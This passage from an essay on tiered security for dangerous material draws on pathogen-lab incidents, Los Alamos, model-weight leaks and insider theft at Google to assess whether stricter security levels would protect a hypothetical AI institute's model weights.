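The best figures come from the pathogen laboratories. Morse cites a review of 727 incident reports from 2004 to 2010, of which 639 were of releases, 88 of losses and none of thefts. Investigators confirmed only one of the losses, which happened during one of 3,412 transfers between laboratories. The FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed the package.

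Zero thefts in seven years is reassuring, but it does not show that the rules prevented anything, because nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without them. It is also statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year, or one every two and a half years. And a theft could go unnoticed, since someone could take a small sample of a culture and grow more without leaving a gap in the inventory.

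Gross took words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents and tracked their use in other patents and a large collection of scanned books. Until 1945, these words were no more common than new words from open patents, but their use jumped once the secrecy orders ended that year. The orders therefore seem to have kept the technology out of public view.

That does not mean they kept it from spies, who do not publish what they learn. Gross leaves out the patents of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs under much stricter secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with full access to the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb.

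### Material in the wrong tier

In 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, an American with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail. No law prevented the purchase. The supplier, a large microbe collection, required only that its customers run a laboratory, so Harris sent a forged letterhead with his home address. The supplier's staff became suspicious when he called to complain about slow delivery and described his planned experiments. Police found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of his car.

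The plague bacteria were effectively in an open tier with a weak identity check. A stricter tier would have stopped the order. Two years later, the United States created one by requiring laboratories to register before sending or receiving listed pathogens. But an alert employee on the telephone had stopped Harris before this rule existed.

### Rules that people ignored

Los Alamos has some of the strictest security of any American laboratory. In 2000, two hard drives with data on nuclear weapons disappeared from a vault there and turned up weeks later behind a photocopier.

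In July 2004, staff could not find two classified computer disks listed in the laboratory's records. A laser also injured an intern's eye that month, and the director stopped almost all work. Restarting it took months. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed. Staff had produced bar codes for them and entered them in the inventory.

The laboratory estimated that the shutdown cost about $120 million, while the government agency responsible for the laboratory estimated about $370 million. Even the lower figure is out of proportion to two missing labels. However, some of the money paid for safety reviews that may have been useful, so not all of it should be attributed to the disks.

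The records were wrong, so moving the disks to a more secure vault would not have helped. A higher security level might have made matters worse by adding more items to count. Having fewer items to lose does help, and the Energy Department had already decided to replace removable disks with computers that store everything on a central server. An AI institute can likewise keep only a few copies of a model's weights and have software rather than people maintain the list of copies.

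### Material that changed tiers

In June 2014, scientists in a high-containment laboratory at the CDC treated anthrax bacteria with acid to kill them. They put a sample on a culture plate, saw no growth after 24 hours, and sent the rest of the material to less secure CDC laboratories. A technician meant to sterilise the plate but could not open the steriliser door, and so returned the plate to the incubator, where colleagues found living bacteria a week later. Dozens of employees may have come into contact with the material, but none became ill.

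In its investigation, the CDC mainly blamed the lack of a written plan that senior staff had reviewed. The scientists had borrowed their method from work on bacteria that are easier to kill. They had also used a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have been good enough.

A stricter containment level would not have prevented the CDC's mistake, since the laboratory was already suitable for live anthrax. It might even have encouraged it, because the harder a building is to work in, the more people want to move material out of it. A longer test before the transfer would have caught the error. In 2015 the US Army discovered that one of its laboratories had also been sending out live anthrax for years, to nearly 200 laboratories in all, in the belief that radiation had killed it.

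An AI institute faces the same risk when developers train a dangerous ability out of a model and then move the model to the open tier. If testers spend a day trying to restore the ability and fail, someone with the weights and a month to try may still succeed.

Model weights have also leaked after developers shared them with selected outsiders. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, under a licence for non-commercial use. Within about a week, somebody had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024, a compressed version of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive attributed the leak to an employee of a customer with early access. A stricter tier that let outsiders use the models without receiving copies would have prevented both leaks.

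### Trusted insiders

In May 2022, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train and run AI models. He pasted the contents into a note-taking program on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDF and uploaded them to a personal account. This avoided checks that might have detected someone copying the original files. A colleague also scanned Ding's badge at the office so that Ding appeared to be at work when he was in China.

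Google noticed some later uploads in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. The company discovered the rest after learning that Ding had appeared at an investors' conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese AI start-up. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

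Some stricter controls would probably have helped in the Ding case, such as limiting each engineer to the documents their work requires, blocking uploads to personal accounts and questioning unusual activity sooner. A daily cap on outgoing data would have made no difference, because the more than 2,000 pages Ding took amount to only about six megabytes of text.

Insiders have defeated security levels higher than Google's. Morse notes that the anthrax in the letters that killed five people in 2001 presumably came from a federal laboratory. In 2006, two years after the expensive shutdown at Los Alamos, police searching a home for drugs found USB drives with classified files that a contractor with a clearance had taken from the laboratory. In both cases the person already had legitimate access, so stronger perimeter security would not have stopped them.

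### Unauthorised access to advanced AI models

No leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of its best model's weights in 2025 or 2026. That is only weak evidence that none occurred, because such thefts are hard to count. The known cases involve people using models they should not have been able to use.

In April 2026, Anthropic was investigating a report that a small group had used Mythos Preview, a model it had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The group had apparently got in through an outside contractor's systems. Anthropic had found no sign that its own systems were affected. If the report is right, the restriction failed at the contractor, where a developer has less control over accounts and passwords.

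Two months earlier, Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in order to train their own. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts could have passed for ordinary customers. Stronger protection for the weights would not have stopped this, because collecting exchanges doesn't require access to the weights. Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts and check who was behind them.

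### What a stricter level would have stopped

| Failure | Main cause | Would a stricter level have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plague bacteria by post, 1995 | Wrong tier | Yes, by requiring registration |
| Missing disks at Los Alamos, 2004 | Right tier, rules ignored | No; the inventory was wrong |
| Live anthrax at the CDC, 2014 | Material moved between tiers | No; the test before the transfer was too short |
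| LLaMA weights, 2023 | Material moved between tiers | Yes, if Meta had kept the weights |
| Google's AI secrets, 2022–23 | Trusted insider | Probably, through narrower access and better monitoring |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Access through a contractor | Perhaps, if the level also bound contractors |

A stricter security level helps most when the original level was too low or let too many people hold a copy. It does little to prevent careless transfers or false records, and it can make both more likely if staff look for ways around it. Moving up RAND's scale can also help against insiders, because the higher levels include measures against them. But an institute could adopt several of those measures, such as shorter access lists, without building a more secure site.

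The table cannot show how common each cause is, because it contains only failures that somebody discovered and made public. It probably understates theft by states, and RAND warned of the same problem with counting break-ins.

### The invented institute's own figures

The hypothetical institute has 150 people in the programme that trains its general model. If protection raised the cost of research as much as the adjusted Ebola figure suggests, those 150 people would publish about as much as 100 people in the open tier with the same budget. With the anthrax figure, they would publish about as much as 40. This range is too wide to be of much use for planning, so the institute decides to measure its own costs.

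The evaluation starts a year before the protected building opens, to provide a baseline. Each team records its spending, its papers and finished software, and the time its members spend waiting for approvals. The interpretability programme, which stays in the open tier, is the comparison group. The comparison is imperfect because training a large model would cost more than interpretability work anyway, but it will show whether expenses are rising everywhere.

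The head of security records every failure and near miss by cause, including those that did no harm. If most of them are faulty transfers, the institute spends its next security money on longer tests before material moves rather than thicker walls. The institute also decides in advance how to respond to a missing item. Staff can immediately close one compartment and check whether the item ever existed. To close the whole building for more than three days, the director must give the council an estimate of what each further week will cost.
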